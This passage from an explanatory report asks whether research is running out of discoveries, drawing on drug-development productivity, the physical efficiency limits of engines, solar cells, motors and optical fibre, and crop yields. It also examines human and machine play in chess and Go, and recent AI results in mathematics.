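In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and James Bosley offered a deeper explanation for the failure of the new tools. They argued that the accuracy of laboratory models matters much more than the number of molecules tested. Suppose laboratory scores and benefits to patients both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 10,000 candidates scores about 3.9 standard deviations above average in the laboratory, so its expected benefit is half that, a little under 2. A drop in the correlation to 0.4 would cancel a hundredfold increase in screening, because a company would then have to screen a million candidates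 to do equally well.

The laboratory models in use could become less accurate overall because accurate models lead to effective drugs and are then no longer needed. Animal tests predicted human responses well for stomach acid and high blood pressure, and researchers used them to find effective drugs. That left diseases such as Alzheimer's, where many treatments that helped mice have failed in people. The argument is plausible, but there are few direct measurements of how well laboratory models predicted human results in earlier decades.

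| Proposed cause | Finite stock, search cost or neither? |
|---|---|
| Companies used up the easy targets | Finite stock if few good targets remain, otherwise search cost |
| New drugs must beat good old ones | Search cost, unless the old drug is close to the best possible |
| Regulators became more cautious | Neither |
| Companies spent money wastefully | Neither |
| Companies relied too much on mass screening | Search cost |
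| Laboratory models predict human results badly | Search cost |

The accuracy argument also changes how much the failure of the new tools should count as evidence. If the tools sped up steps that were not holding research back, we would expect them to fail even with thousands of good drugs left to find, so the likelihood ratio between a finite stock and rising search costs would be close to 1.

Eroom's law has also stopped holding, at least for now. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved about 22 new drugs a year from 2005 to 2010, about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024, and 46 in 2025. Spending rose as well, so approvals per dollar increased by less. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and two co-authors, dates the turnaround to about 2010 and attributes much of it to better information about the causes of disease, including evidence from human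 genetics.

A nearly empty stock would probably not produce a fifteen-year recovery. But about half of recent approvals are for rare diseases, where trials are small and there is often no older drug to outperform. Companies may have switched to easier targets without getting any better at treating common illnesses. Obesity is a counterexample. Semaglutide, approved for weight loss in 2021, reduced body weight by about 15 per cent in its main trial, far more than earlier pills did.

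On balance, the drug data favour costly search, with some help from regulation and waste. They don't rule out depletion in particular diseases.

### Which of these tests have data?

The best evidence concerns new instruments and comes from asteroids, elements, drugs and the Barbados sugarcane programme. But nearly all of it comes from single fields, and people remember the instruments that worked. A fair test would require listing the major instruments in advance and tracking the results of every one.

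Hardly any data exist on whether new fields start out as productive as old ones did. Economists would need to measure research effort from a field's first years, when it often has no name and nobody reports its budget. They would also have to include fields that failed.

Evidence on outsiders is patchy but encouraging. In *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, Karim Lakhani and colleagues (2007) studied 166 problems that company laboratories had failed to solve and then posted on the website InnoCentive. Outsiders solved about 30 per cent of them. Companies presumably posted problems they thought somebody could solve, so the figure may not apply to research in general. AI systems will provide a larger test of whether outsiders can solve problems that specialists could not.

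The size of improvements is easy to measure for crops and chips, but the athletics estimates showed that it takes a great many results to find a limit from those measurements.

There are many one-off estimates of rediscovery but no consistent series for recent decades, when depletion should be easiest to see. Clancy suggests a promising test, which is to take the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West during the Cold War and count how many had a Western counterpart. If 90 did, Western mathematicians had already found most of the important results that Soviet mathematicians could reach, and if only 10 did, they had missed most of them.

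## Which technologies have reached physical limits, and what did research on them look like?

Large electric motors, large transformers and the best error-correcting codes are within about 1 per cent of their limits, and silicon solar cells are within 4 per cent. Physicists can calculate the best possible performance of such technologies, so we can check whether research looked different as the technologies approached their limits. In some cases progress slowed as the limit got closer, but in others it sped up near the limit or stalled well short of it.

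A performance limit is a ceiling on one measure, such as efficiency, under stated assumptions. Engineers have often got past a limit by building something that didn't meet those assumptions.

### Four limits and the current records

The Carnot limit, the formula for heat engines from earlier (1 − T_cold/T_hot), follows from the rule that total entropy can't fall. Taking heat Q from a hot source lowers the source's entropy by Q/T_hot. To offset this, the engine has to release at least Q × T_cold/T_hot of waste heat into its surroundings, and only the rest can become work.

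The most efficient large heat engines are combined-cycle power stations, which burn gas in one turbine and use its hot exhaust to make steam for another. One plant in Japan runs its gas turbine at 1,650°C (1,923 kelvin) and is more than 64 per cent efficient, according to Turbomachinery International's *MHPS’s T-Point 2 enters commercial operation with 60 Hz gas turbine*. With surroundings at 15°C (288 kelvin), the limit on its efficiency is 1 − 288/1,923, or 85 per cent. The record is 64.18 per cent, which Keadby 2 in England reached in May 2024, according to Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*.

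The practical limit is lower because the heat doesn't all enter at the top temperature. If the turbine compresses air 25-fold, compression heats the air to about 450°C, and the burning fuel then heats it to 1,650°C. The effective average temperature is about 1,230 kelvin, which lowers the limit to 77 per cent. Gülen estimates in *A Revised Outlook on the Future Prospects for Gas Turbine Development* that the best plants reach about 82 per cent of the limit calculated this way. Some of the remaining loss comes from combustion itself, and better turbines can't recover it.

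The Betz limit applies to wind turbines. A rotor that stopped the wind completely would block its own supply of air, and one that didn't slow the wind at all would get no energy from it. Suppose the air leaves at a fraction b of its original speed. The rotor then takes 1 − b² of the energy in each kilogram of air, but the flow of air through it falls to (1 + b)/2 of what it would be without a turbine. The share of the wind's energy that it captures is

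(1 + b)(1 − b²)/2,

which is highest when b is 1/3. The limit is 16/27, or 59.3 per cent. Large modern rotors capture just under 50 per cent at best.

William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the efficiency limit for solar cells in 1961. A cell's material has a band gap, the minimum energy that a particle of light needs to free an electron. The gap in silicon is 1.12 electronvolts. Particles with less energy pass through unused, and a particle with 2.24 electronvolts yields no more electrical energy than one with 1.12, because the extra energy turns into heat. A wider gap wastes less energy per particle but lets more particles through. The cell also inevitably loses a little energy by emitting light. The best compromise, a gap of about 1.34 electronvolts, gives an efficiency of 33.7 per cent.

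A single-junction silicon solar cell can convert at most 29.4 per cent of the energy in sunlight into electricity, partly because silicon's band gap is not ideal. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi set the record for silicon in September 2026, at 28.29 per cent (Bellini 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). Cells made of gallium arsenide, a more expensive material, have reached 29.1 per cent.

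The last of the four limits applies to communication. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N can carry at most

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second with as few errors as we like. With a bandwidth of 1 megahertz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, that is 4 million bits per second. Engineers approach the limit with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that the receiver can repair damaged ones. In 2001 researchers simulated a code that came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, which means that it needed less than 1 per cent more signal power than the theoretical minimum. The code worked on blocks of 10 million bits. A phone call can't wait for blocks that long, and codes for short blocks need noticeably more power.

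### Why percentage gains vanish near a limit

If a device has efficiency e and its limit is L, further research can raise its efficiency by a factor of at most L/e. For example, a device that is 95 per cent efficient, with a limit of 100 per cent, can improve by a factor of at most 1.053.

Percentage gains in efficiency shrink long before a device reaches its limit, even if researchers remain just as good at removing losses. Suppose each research programme costs the same and halves the energy that a device wastes. Starting from 80 per cent, efficiency rises to 90, 95 and then 97.5 per cent. These are improvements of 12.5, 5.6 and 2.6 per cent, so research productivity more than halves from each programme to the next. All future programmes together can raise efficiency by only another 2.6 per cent.

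The table compares the best results with the limits. The last column is the most that performance could still improve.

| Technology | Limit | Best result | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat engine with gas at 1,650°C | 85% | 64.2% | 32% |
| Open wind rotor | 59.3% | just under 50% | about 20% |
| Solar cell with one junction, any material | 33.7% | 29.1% | 16% |
| Silicon solar cell | 29.4% | 28.3% | 4% |
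| Error-correcting code, very long blocks | Shannon limit | 0.04 decibels away | 1% |
| Large electric motor | 100% | 99.13% | 0.9% |
| Large transformer | 100% | about 99.8% | 0.2% |
| White LED | about 370 lumens per watt | 303 lumens per watt | about 20% |
| Ammonia from natural gas | about 21 gigajoules per tonne | about 28 gigajoules per tonne | about 33% |

The LED limit depends on how accurately the light has to show colours. People see green best, so a lamp that gave off only green light could produce up to 683 lumens per watt, but colours would be hard to tell apart under it. The ammonia figure is the energy in the smallest amount of natural gas that could supply the reaction, and the remaining gain is the extra ammonia a perfect plant could make from the same gas.

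Motors show how little is left to gain near a limit. The manufacturer ABB held the efficiency record for large synchronous motors at 99.05 per cent from 2017 and raised it to 99.13 per cent in 2025. Efficiency rose by 0.08 percentage points in eight years, while energy losses fell by about 8 per cent. Progress was therefore about a hundred times faster when measured by wasted energy.

Gains this small can still be worth paying for. ABB's standard design is 98.64 per cent efficient, and the company expects the more efficient motor to save a steel plant in India $5.9 million in electricity costs over 25 years. The plant should recover the extra cost in just over three months.

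### Limits of a design and limits of a function

The Shockley–Queisser limit applies to solar cells with a single junction, where one material receives the whole spectrum. A tandem cell has two junctions. Its upper layer, often a crystal called a perovskite, absorbs the high-energy light and lets the rest through to silicon underneath, so less energy turns into heat. LONGi (2026) puts the efficiency limit for this design at up to 43 per cent.

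LONGi's tandem solar cells reached an efficiency of 33.9 per cent in November 2023, just above the single-junction limit, and 35.5 per cent in July 2026, according to pv Europe's *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells*. More expensive cells with several junctions had passed the limit years before, although a company announcement carried by AAP called the 2023 result the first to do so.

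Adding layers raises the limit further, to about 87 per cent for a cell with infinitely many layers and lenses to concentrate the sunlight. Any solar device is also subject to the Carnot limit, which is 95 per cent for a solar surface at about 5,800 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin. Silicon cells are within 4 per cent of the limit for silicon but at less than a third of the limit for turning sunlight into work.

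Optical fibre is an even better example, because research on the older design, solid silica fibre, had stalled near its limit. Tiny irregularities in the glass scatter light, which makes a loss of about 0.14 decibels per kilometre unavoidable. Petrovich, Numkam Fokoua and colleagues report in *Broadband optical fibre with an attenuation lower than 0.1 decibel per kilometre* that the record loss fell only from 0.154 in 1985 to 0.1396 in 2024. That improvement raised the share of light that arrives after 100 kilometres from 2.9 to 4.0 per cent.

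A fibre reported in 2025 guides light through a hollow core surrounded by thin glass tubes. Air scatters far less light than glass does. The fibre's loss was 0.091 decibels per kilometre, so 12 per cent of the light would remain after 100 kilometres. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026) gives a newer minimum loss of 0.040 decibels per kilometre, which would leave 40 per cent after the same distance.

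Such low losses are hard to measure in short fibres. When Petrovich and colleagues tested an earlier fibre about 4 kilometres long, different techniques gave losses from 0.055 to 0.11. They got the 0.091 result from a 15-kilometre fibre, and several methods agreed on it. Their model predicts losses as low as 0.018 for a fibre with a wider core, but that fibre would be stiffer and would lose light in bends tighter than a 16-centimetre radius.

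For most of two decades, hollow fibres had lost much more light than solid ones. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) reports that an earlier type reached a loss of about 1.2 decibels per kilometre, at which only a trillionth of the light would survive 100 kilometres. A different way of confining the light brought the loss down to 0.65 in 2019 and 0.174 in 2022. Anyone who followed only the best fibre would have seen almost no progress for four decades and missed a worse design that was improving quickly enough to overtake it.

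The Betz limit also depends on the design. A rotor inside a funnel can produce more than 59.3 per cent of the energy in the wind that would cross the rotor's area without the funnel, because the funnel draws in air from a wider area. But engineers have gained much more by making rotors bigger. Doubling the length of the blades quadruples the area they sweep, and therefore the power, even if efficiency stays the same.

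A device powered only by heat flowing between two given temperatures can't beat the Carnot limit, however it is designed. Engineers can raise the upper temperature, or they can avoid turning the fuel's energy into heat first. A fuel cell makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction, and for methane the theoretical limit is close to 100 per cent of the fuel's usable energy. *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025), a company release, reports that a fuel-cell plant reached 74.2 per cent efficiency and calls this a record for thermal power plants. But a fuel cell isn't a heat engine, so the Carnot limit doesn't apply to it.

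Shannon's limit is equally firm for a given bandwidth, signal power and noise. Saber and Jiang review the assumptions behind optical networks and find that hollow fibre changes many of them but leaves this one in place. Hollow fibre does change the numbers that go into the formula. Less of the signal is lost on the way, and engineers can use stronger signals because powerful light distorts itself far less in air than in glass. They can also lay a second cable, so the limit on one channel doesn't limit how much data two cities can exchange.

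A technology can also improve greatly in other ways after its efficiency stops rising. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the mid-1970s, while the record efficiency of silicon cells has less than doubled. A motor that is 99.13 per cent efficient could still become cheaper, last longer or use less copper. For perovskites, durability and size matter more than record efficiency. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists a perovskite cell that reached 28.0 per cent, close to the best silicon, but measured only 0.05 square centimetres. The best perovskite module it lists with an area of at least 0.7 square metres was 19.3 per cent efficient.

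### Does slow progress show that a limit is close?

Gas-fired power stations come closest to the pattern we might expect. The first commercial gas turbine for generating electricity, built in Switzerland in 1939, was 17.4 per cent efficient. In 1992 the US Department of Energy set a target of 60 per cent by 2000, but engineers took about a decade longer to reach it, according to *Étude on Gas Turbine Combined Cycle Power Plant*. The record was 60.75 per cent in 2011, 63.08 per cent in 2018 and 64.18 per cent in 2024. The turbine maker GE said in 2016 that raising efficiency by 1 per cent normally takes ten years of development.

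Most of the difficulty in making gas turbines more efficient comes from materials, not from the Carnot limit. In *Modern Gas Turbine Combined Cycle* (Turbomachinery International, 2013), Gülen explained that the only path to further gains was hotter gas at correspondingly higher pressure, and that turbine blades need cooling to survive it. Blades that needed no cooling air would be the biggest improvement. Today's alloys set this limit, and a new material could raise it.

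Gülen wrote in 2013 that it was hard to see how plants could approach 65 per cent efficiency any time soon. By 2024 the record was less than a percentage point away. In Turbomachinery International's *The fine print in world record efficiency claims*, Gülen objects that published efficiencies often ignore some of the power a plant itself uses, and that showcase plants have unusually favourable sites. Ordinary plants may therefore be further from 65 per cent than the record suggests.

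Silicon cells show almost the opposite pattern, with faster progress near the limit than during a long plateau further from it. The record efficiency stood at about 25 per cent from 1999 to 2014. The limit of 29.4 per cent was still 18 per cent higher than the record, though an observer might have concluded that silicon was finished. The record then rose to 26.81 per cent in November 2022 and 28.29 per cent in September 2026, so researchers closed more than half of the remaining gap in less than four years.

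Research productivity may still have fallen while the record climbed, because solar manufacturing grew enormously over the period and companies probably put much more effort into cells. But anyone who judged the distance to the limit by the pace of progress would have been wrong in 2014, and would be wrong again now.

Research on error-correcting codes also seemed finished before it was. A 1971 workshop in Florida became notorious among engineers for the claim that coding was dead. Practical codes at the time still needed roughly twice the signal power that Shannon's limit requires. In 1993 French researchers introduced turbo codes, which needed less than 20 per cent more power than the minimum. Robert Gallager had invented the family of codes behind the 2001 result in the early 1960s, but engineers largely ignored it for three decades because computers were too slow to use it. Progress had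 stalled because engineers lacked sufficient computing power and a necessary idea, and it resumed when they had both.

In all these cases, engineers could calculate the limit without looking at research productivity. For chips, research productivity would have been a misleading guide to the limit, since it fell steeply for decades while transistor counts kept doubling.

### Crop yields and photosynthesis

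Corn provides a more direct test, because we have both a measure of research productivity and a rough estimate of its physical limit. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of research on corn seeds fell 52-fold between 1969 and 2009. If a limit on photosynthesis caused this decline, corn should have been close to that limit by 2009.

In 2008 the plant scientists Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort estimated the maximum share of the energy in sunlight that plants could store. Only about 49 per cent of the energy comes at wavelengths that plants can use. Reflection and losses in capturing the light reduce this to about 37 per cent. Corn then loses most of the rest while making sugars, which leaves 8.5 per cent. It burns some of those sugars to stay alive, so the limit for corn and similar plants is about 6 per cent. For wheat, rice and soybeans the limit is 4.6 per cent, because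 they also lose energy in a side reaction called photorespiration.

A field in the American Corn Belt receives roughly 2,500 megajoules of sunlight per square metre in a growing season. Storing 6 per cent of that would produce about 8.5 kilograms of dry plant matter per square metre. If half of it were grain, the limit on yield would be about 43 tonnes of dry grain per hectare. Average US corn yields were about 4.6 tonnes of dry grain per hectare in 1969 and 8.7 tonnes in 2009, or 11 and 20 per cent of that limit.

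In the simplest ceiling model from earlier, research productivity is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling. That distance shrank from 89 to 80 per cent, which would lower research productivity by a factor of only 1.1, so almost all of the 52-fold fall must have had other causes.

The limit is a rough estimate, and young plants miss much of the light because their leaves don't yet cover the ground. The best plots also come much closer to the limit than the average farm does. The winner of a 2023 US yield contest harvested the equivalent of about 33 tonnes of dry grain per hectare, with intensive management. But even if that were the true ceiling, the shrinking distance to it would explain only about a 1.2-fold fall in research productivity. The contest result also suggests that water, nutrients and pests limit average yields more than photosynthesis does.

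The share of a wheat plant's above-ground weight that goes into grain may be close to a limit. Breeders raised it from about a third to about half over the twentieth century, but it probably can't go much above 60 per cent because the plant still needs stems and leaves. A breeder who relied only on raising this share would have little left to gain, even though wheat stores far less energy than photosynthesis allows.

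This is one reason researchers have turned to photosynthesis. In 2019 an American team reported that tobacco plants with an engineered shortcut for photorespiration produced about 40 per cent more biomass in field trials. Corn already avoids most photorespiration, so a similar change would help it less than wheat, rice and soybeans.

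## What happened in chess and Go when machines passed the best humans?

Machines far surpassed the level where human play had stalled, and people then improved by studying the machines. In Go, the quality of professionals' moves had hardly changed for 66 years when a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. That plateau was far below the limit of the game. Both games do have a limit, perfect play, and the best chess programs may be close to it.

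### How flat was human play?

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to estimate the professional's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. If those chances were 47 and 50 per cent, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

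Scores were nearly flat from 1950 to 2016. Professionals studied the game full-time throughout those years, so if we treat their study as research, its productivity was close to zero. (Shin and colleagues scored only the first 60 moves of each game, so they could have missed progress in the later stages.)

The style of play in Go started to change before 2016. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured "strategic tension", roughly how much the fate of each group of stones depends on the rest of the board. In professional games it was stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise in 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Go programs had recently improved by 2008 but were still much weaker than professionals. More tension doesn't mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games.

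Chess is harder to judge because its main records are Elo ratings, which only compare players with each other. A player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points implies a score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 implies 0.91. If every player improved equally, nobody's rating would change.

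The record chess rating has had two long plateaus. Bobby Fischer's 2785, set in July 1972, stood until Garry Kasparov reached 2800 in January 1990. Magnus Carlsen's 2882 has stood since May 2014, according to *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (Howard, 2026).

Programs can also judge the quality of chess moves. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used this method to compare games from the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Players with the same rating made moves of about the same quality in all three periods, so the higher ratings of recent champions reflect better play. Ratings based on results and ratings based on moves differ much more for the nineteenth century. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023), Ken Regan notes that one system rates Paul Morphy, the best player of the 1850s, well over 2700 by comparing him with his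 contemporaries, while the quality of his moves puts him below 2500.

*Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* (Regan, Macieja and Haworth) describes steady progress since the mid-1800s, but its figures for whole tournaments look more like a plateau followed by a jump. The move-based rating is 2575 for the finals of St Petersburg 1914, 2580 for New York 1927 and 2517 for Linares 1994, while the eleven listed events from 2006 to 2010 average about 2730. These are only a few tournaments and the figures vary a lot, but elite chess may have improved little for most of the twentieth century.

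Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) cover the end of that period in a larger study, *Computers and chess masters*, which analysed the moves of the top 20 players in each year from 1985 to 2021. They describe the improvement as mostly steady, but their fitted curve is flat until the mid-to-late 1990s, rises until the early 2010s and then levels off.

### How the machines got ahead

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its programmers had written and tuned with the help of grandmasters. Programs for ordinary computers soon caught up. Bilalić and colleagues report that the best publicly available program reached a rating of 2872 in 2006, higher than any person had reached.

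The same approach failed in Go, where a player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and rules for judging a position are very hard to write. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by 4 games to 1.

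AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves and learned by playing itself. In each position, it searched ahead for a better move than its network had first suggested, then trained the network to predict that move and the winner of the game. Each improvement in the network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

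| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating by DeepMind's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, early 2017 | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | no | 5,185 |

The 1,446-point rating gap between AlphaGo Zero and the program that beat Lee implies that the older program would win about 1 game in 4,000. During its training, AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of sequences that professionals hadn't known. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

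AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. It won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. That score corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. Learning without human games brought a much smaller gain in chess than in Go, perhaps because chess programs had less room left to improve.

### What people learned from the machines

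Go professionals improved quickly once they could study with the new programs. Shin and colleagues found that scores rose by about 0.6 points for ordinary moves and 1.1 points for novel ones. A novel move is the first in a game to make its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game on record. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move would add up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who still played at the old level. That would turn an even game into a 68 per cent chance of winning, by KataGo's estimate.

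The figures for novelty also suggest why the plateau lasted so long. Before 2016, a novel move scored on average 0.6 points lower than an ordinary one. Players who tried something new usually made a worse move, so it made sense for each of them to stick with tradition even though much better moves existed. After 2016, the gap shrank to about 0.1 points.

Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Scores also rose among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They rose after move 20 as well, when almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

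AlphaGo's victory alone did not raise the quality of human play in Go. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study by Choi and co-authors in which quality stayed level until a strong free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years and levelled off. They also describe a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) also found that people seem to benefit from seeing a program's reasoning.

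The evidence from chess is less clear. Top players improved from the late 1990s, but they got databases and the internet at about the same time as strong programs. Players certainly learned faster, as the record age for the youngest grandmaster stood at about 15½ years from 1958 to 1991 and had fallen to 12 years and 7 months by 2002. Programs like AlphaZero had no clear effect on the best players' move quality, perhaps because they had already studied with stronger-than-human programs for over a decade.

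The best human players may still have had something to learn from AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for concepts behind its plans. They kept the concepts that another network could learn and that contained information missing from human games, then turned them into chess puzzles. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop solely to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move weakens the opposing king enough to make a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later.

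Four grandmasters tried 12 or 16 chess puzzles each, studied AlphaZero's analysis and then tried the same number of new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the analysis and 24 of 52 afterwards. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44, though the smallest gain was a single puzzle. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they learned from AlphaZero, because the new puzzles may have been easier and there was no comparison group.

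The old plateau in Go was clearly below the limit of the game, and a little below the limit of human ability, since people improved once they could learn from stronger programs. But they levelled off again within two years, still far behind the programs. In chess, Carlsen's rating record has stood for twelve years, even though every professional can consult a program that would easily beat him. These newer plateaus are better evidence of human limits than the old one in Go, because a shortage of good examples can no longer explain them.

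### How near is perfect play?

Chess, Go and checkers involve no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. In principle, a computer can find that result by working backwards from the positions that end the game. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position the opponent must lose, a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent can win, and a draw otherwise.

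In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved checkers, 18 years after they began. The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions, and it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, had lost fewer than ten games in 45 years. Top checkers players and top Go players had both gone decades without much visible improvement, but only the checkers players were close to the ceiling.

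Nobody has proved how a perfectly played game of chess would end, but most experts expect a draw. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, thought so too, although 75 per cent of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner. In Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games had a winner, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) puts the share of draws at up to 65 to 75 per cent among elite players and 95 per cent among top programs, but gives no source for either figure.

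AlphaZero's games against itself support the same conclusion. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that draws became more common when AlphaZero had more time per move. White, who moves first, scored 51.8 per cent with one second per move and 50.8 per cent with one minute. If perfect play leads to a draw, White's score should approach 50 per cent as play improves.

Rating gains have slowed as well. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 257 points between November 2018 and October 2021, but only 48 between then and January 2026. We would expect this near a ceiling, but frequent draws exaggerate the slowdown. If one program beats another in 10 games out of 100 and draws the other 90, its lead is only 35 points. Even a perfect player could not be rated far above an opponent that nearly always draws against it.

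Testers therefore start games from lopsided positions. The organisers of the main computer championship choose openings that heavily favour one side and have the programs take turns playing that side, according to the African Chess Confederation. In the early 2026 final, 64 of the 100 games had a winner, compared with 19 in the early 2019 final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish beat Reckless, a newcomer, by 59 to 41. Since both programs had the same chances with each opening, the margin suggests that even the best programs still make mistakes in difficult positions.

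The size of recent gains depends a lot on the test. The Stockfish team reported that version 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, but the difference is 10 points in the index's ratings for long games. The team reported that Stockfish 19, the latest version, was up to 44 points stronger than version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56 per cent against it. Ratings from different lists can't be compared. Stockfish 18 has 3627 points on the index, but 4093 and 3829 on two lists for chess with altered starting positions (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*).

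Regan and colleagues estimated that a perfect player would be rated below 3600 on the human scale. They reasoned that if a grandmaster rated 2800 could draw even one game in 50 against such a player and lost the rest, the rating gap would be at most about 800 points. But players who never make errors could still have different ratings. In a drawn position, several moves may keep the draw, and a player who chose the most confusing one would win more games than one who chose at random.

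Draws between top programs also don't prove that either is near perfection, because they could share the same weaknesses. Go programs turned out to have a serious one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, and these programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against it. They don't play well in general, but they lead KataGo into serious mistakes. The same method works against other top programs, and human experts can learn it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games.

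A perfect player would have no such weakness, so *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) treats these wins as a lower bound on the gap between a program's worst-case play and optimal play. A program can be rated over a thousand points above every human and still play far below the ceiling in some positions.

### How much are the games like research?

The strongest parallel between Go and research is that experts in both can mistake the best known work for the best possible. Go professionals could compare themselves only with each other and with past masters, so they couldn't tell how much better they could play. Researchers are usually in the same position. In the search model, the professionals kept drawing from a much narrower range of moves than AlphaGo Zero did.

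The speed at which machines passed humans is much less likely to carry over to laboratory research. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games in three days, at almost no cost per game. A laboratory running one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to do as many experiments, and 1,000 laboratories would still need 13 years.

Simulation is also exact in Go, because the rules fully describe how the game works. A simulated patient is only as accurate as the biological knowledge used to build it. A program that searched millions of simulated drugs might mostly find errors in the simulation, much as the opponents that Wang and colleagues trained found errors in KataGo. Laboratory models of disease have the same problem, as the drug data showed.

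Every game of Go also ends with a clear winner, whereas it can take decades to learn how valuable a discovery is. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to check there than at the frontier of science or medicine.

Research has open-ended goals, which make it harder to automate than chess but also make its ceilings easier to escape. The rules of chess fix the best possible result, so a player can't get out of a drawn position by inventing a new piece. Researchers can change what counts as the best result, as engineers did when they got past the limit of glass fibre by sending light through air.

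If easy practice and quick scoring mattered most, machines should pass people first in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. They should take longest in fields such as Alzheimer's research, where a single trial can last years.

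## What have AI systems found in fields where human progress had slowed?

Since 2025, AI systems have solved several mathematical problems that people had been stuck on for decades. In two cases, most experts had wrongly believed that the best known result was close to the best possible. But some of the gains are tiny, and there is much less evidence from fields that depend on experiments.

In mathematics, problems that ask for the best possible value of something are a better test of whether a field has run out of discoveries than most open problems are. When people stop improving on the best known value, the reason could be that no better one exists. With most other open problems, hardly anyone doubts that there is an answer to find.

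### Records that had stopped improving

The standard method taught in school for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49 and also works on blocks of larger matrices. In May 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found one that takes 48. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

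*ResearchEVO* (2026), which describes a rival system, overstates this result by calling it the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years. Theorists had found faster methods for very large matrices by the late 1970s, and an earlier DeepMind system had needed only 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The new method saves about 2 per cent of the multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices and 10 per cent for 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, where it is applied five times over.

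People still did a lot of the work with AlphaEvolve. They had to describe the problem, supply a first program and decide how to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules led the system to valid solutions.

The unit distance problem is a better test, because experts thought they knew the limit. The task is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly 1 apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he later conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Under this conjecture, the largest number of pairs is n^(1+δ), where δ (delta) shrinks to zero as n grows.

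An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by finding arrangements for which δ stays above zero. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof and added their reflections in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Noga Alon, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

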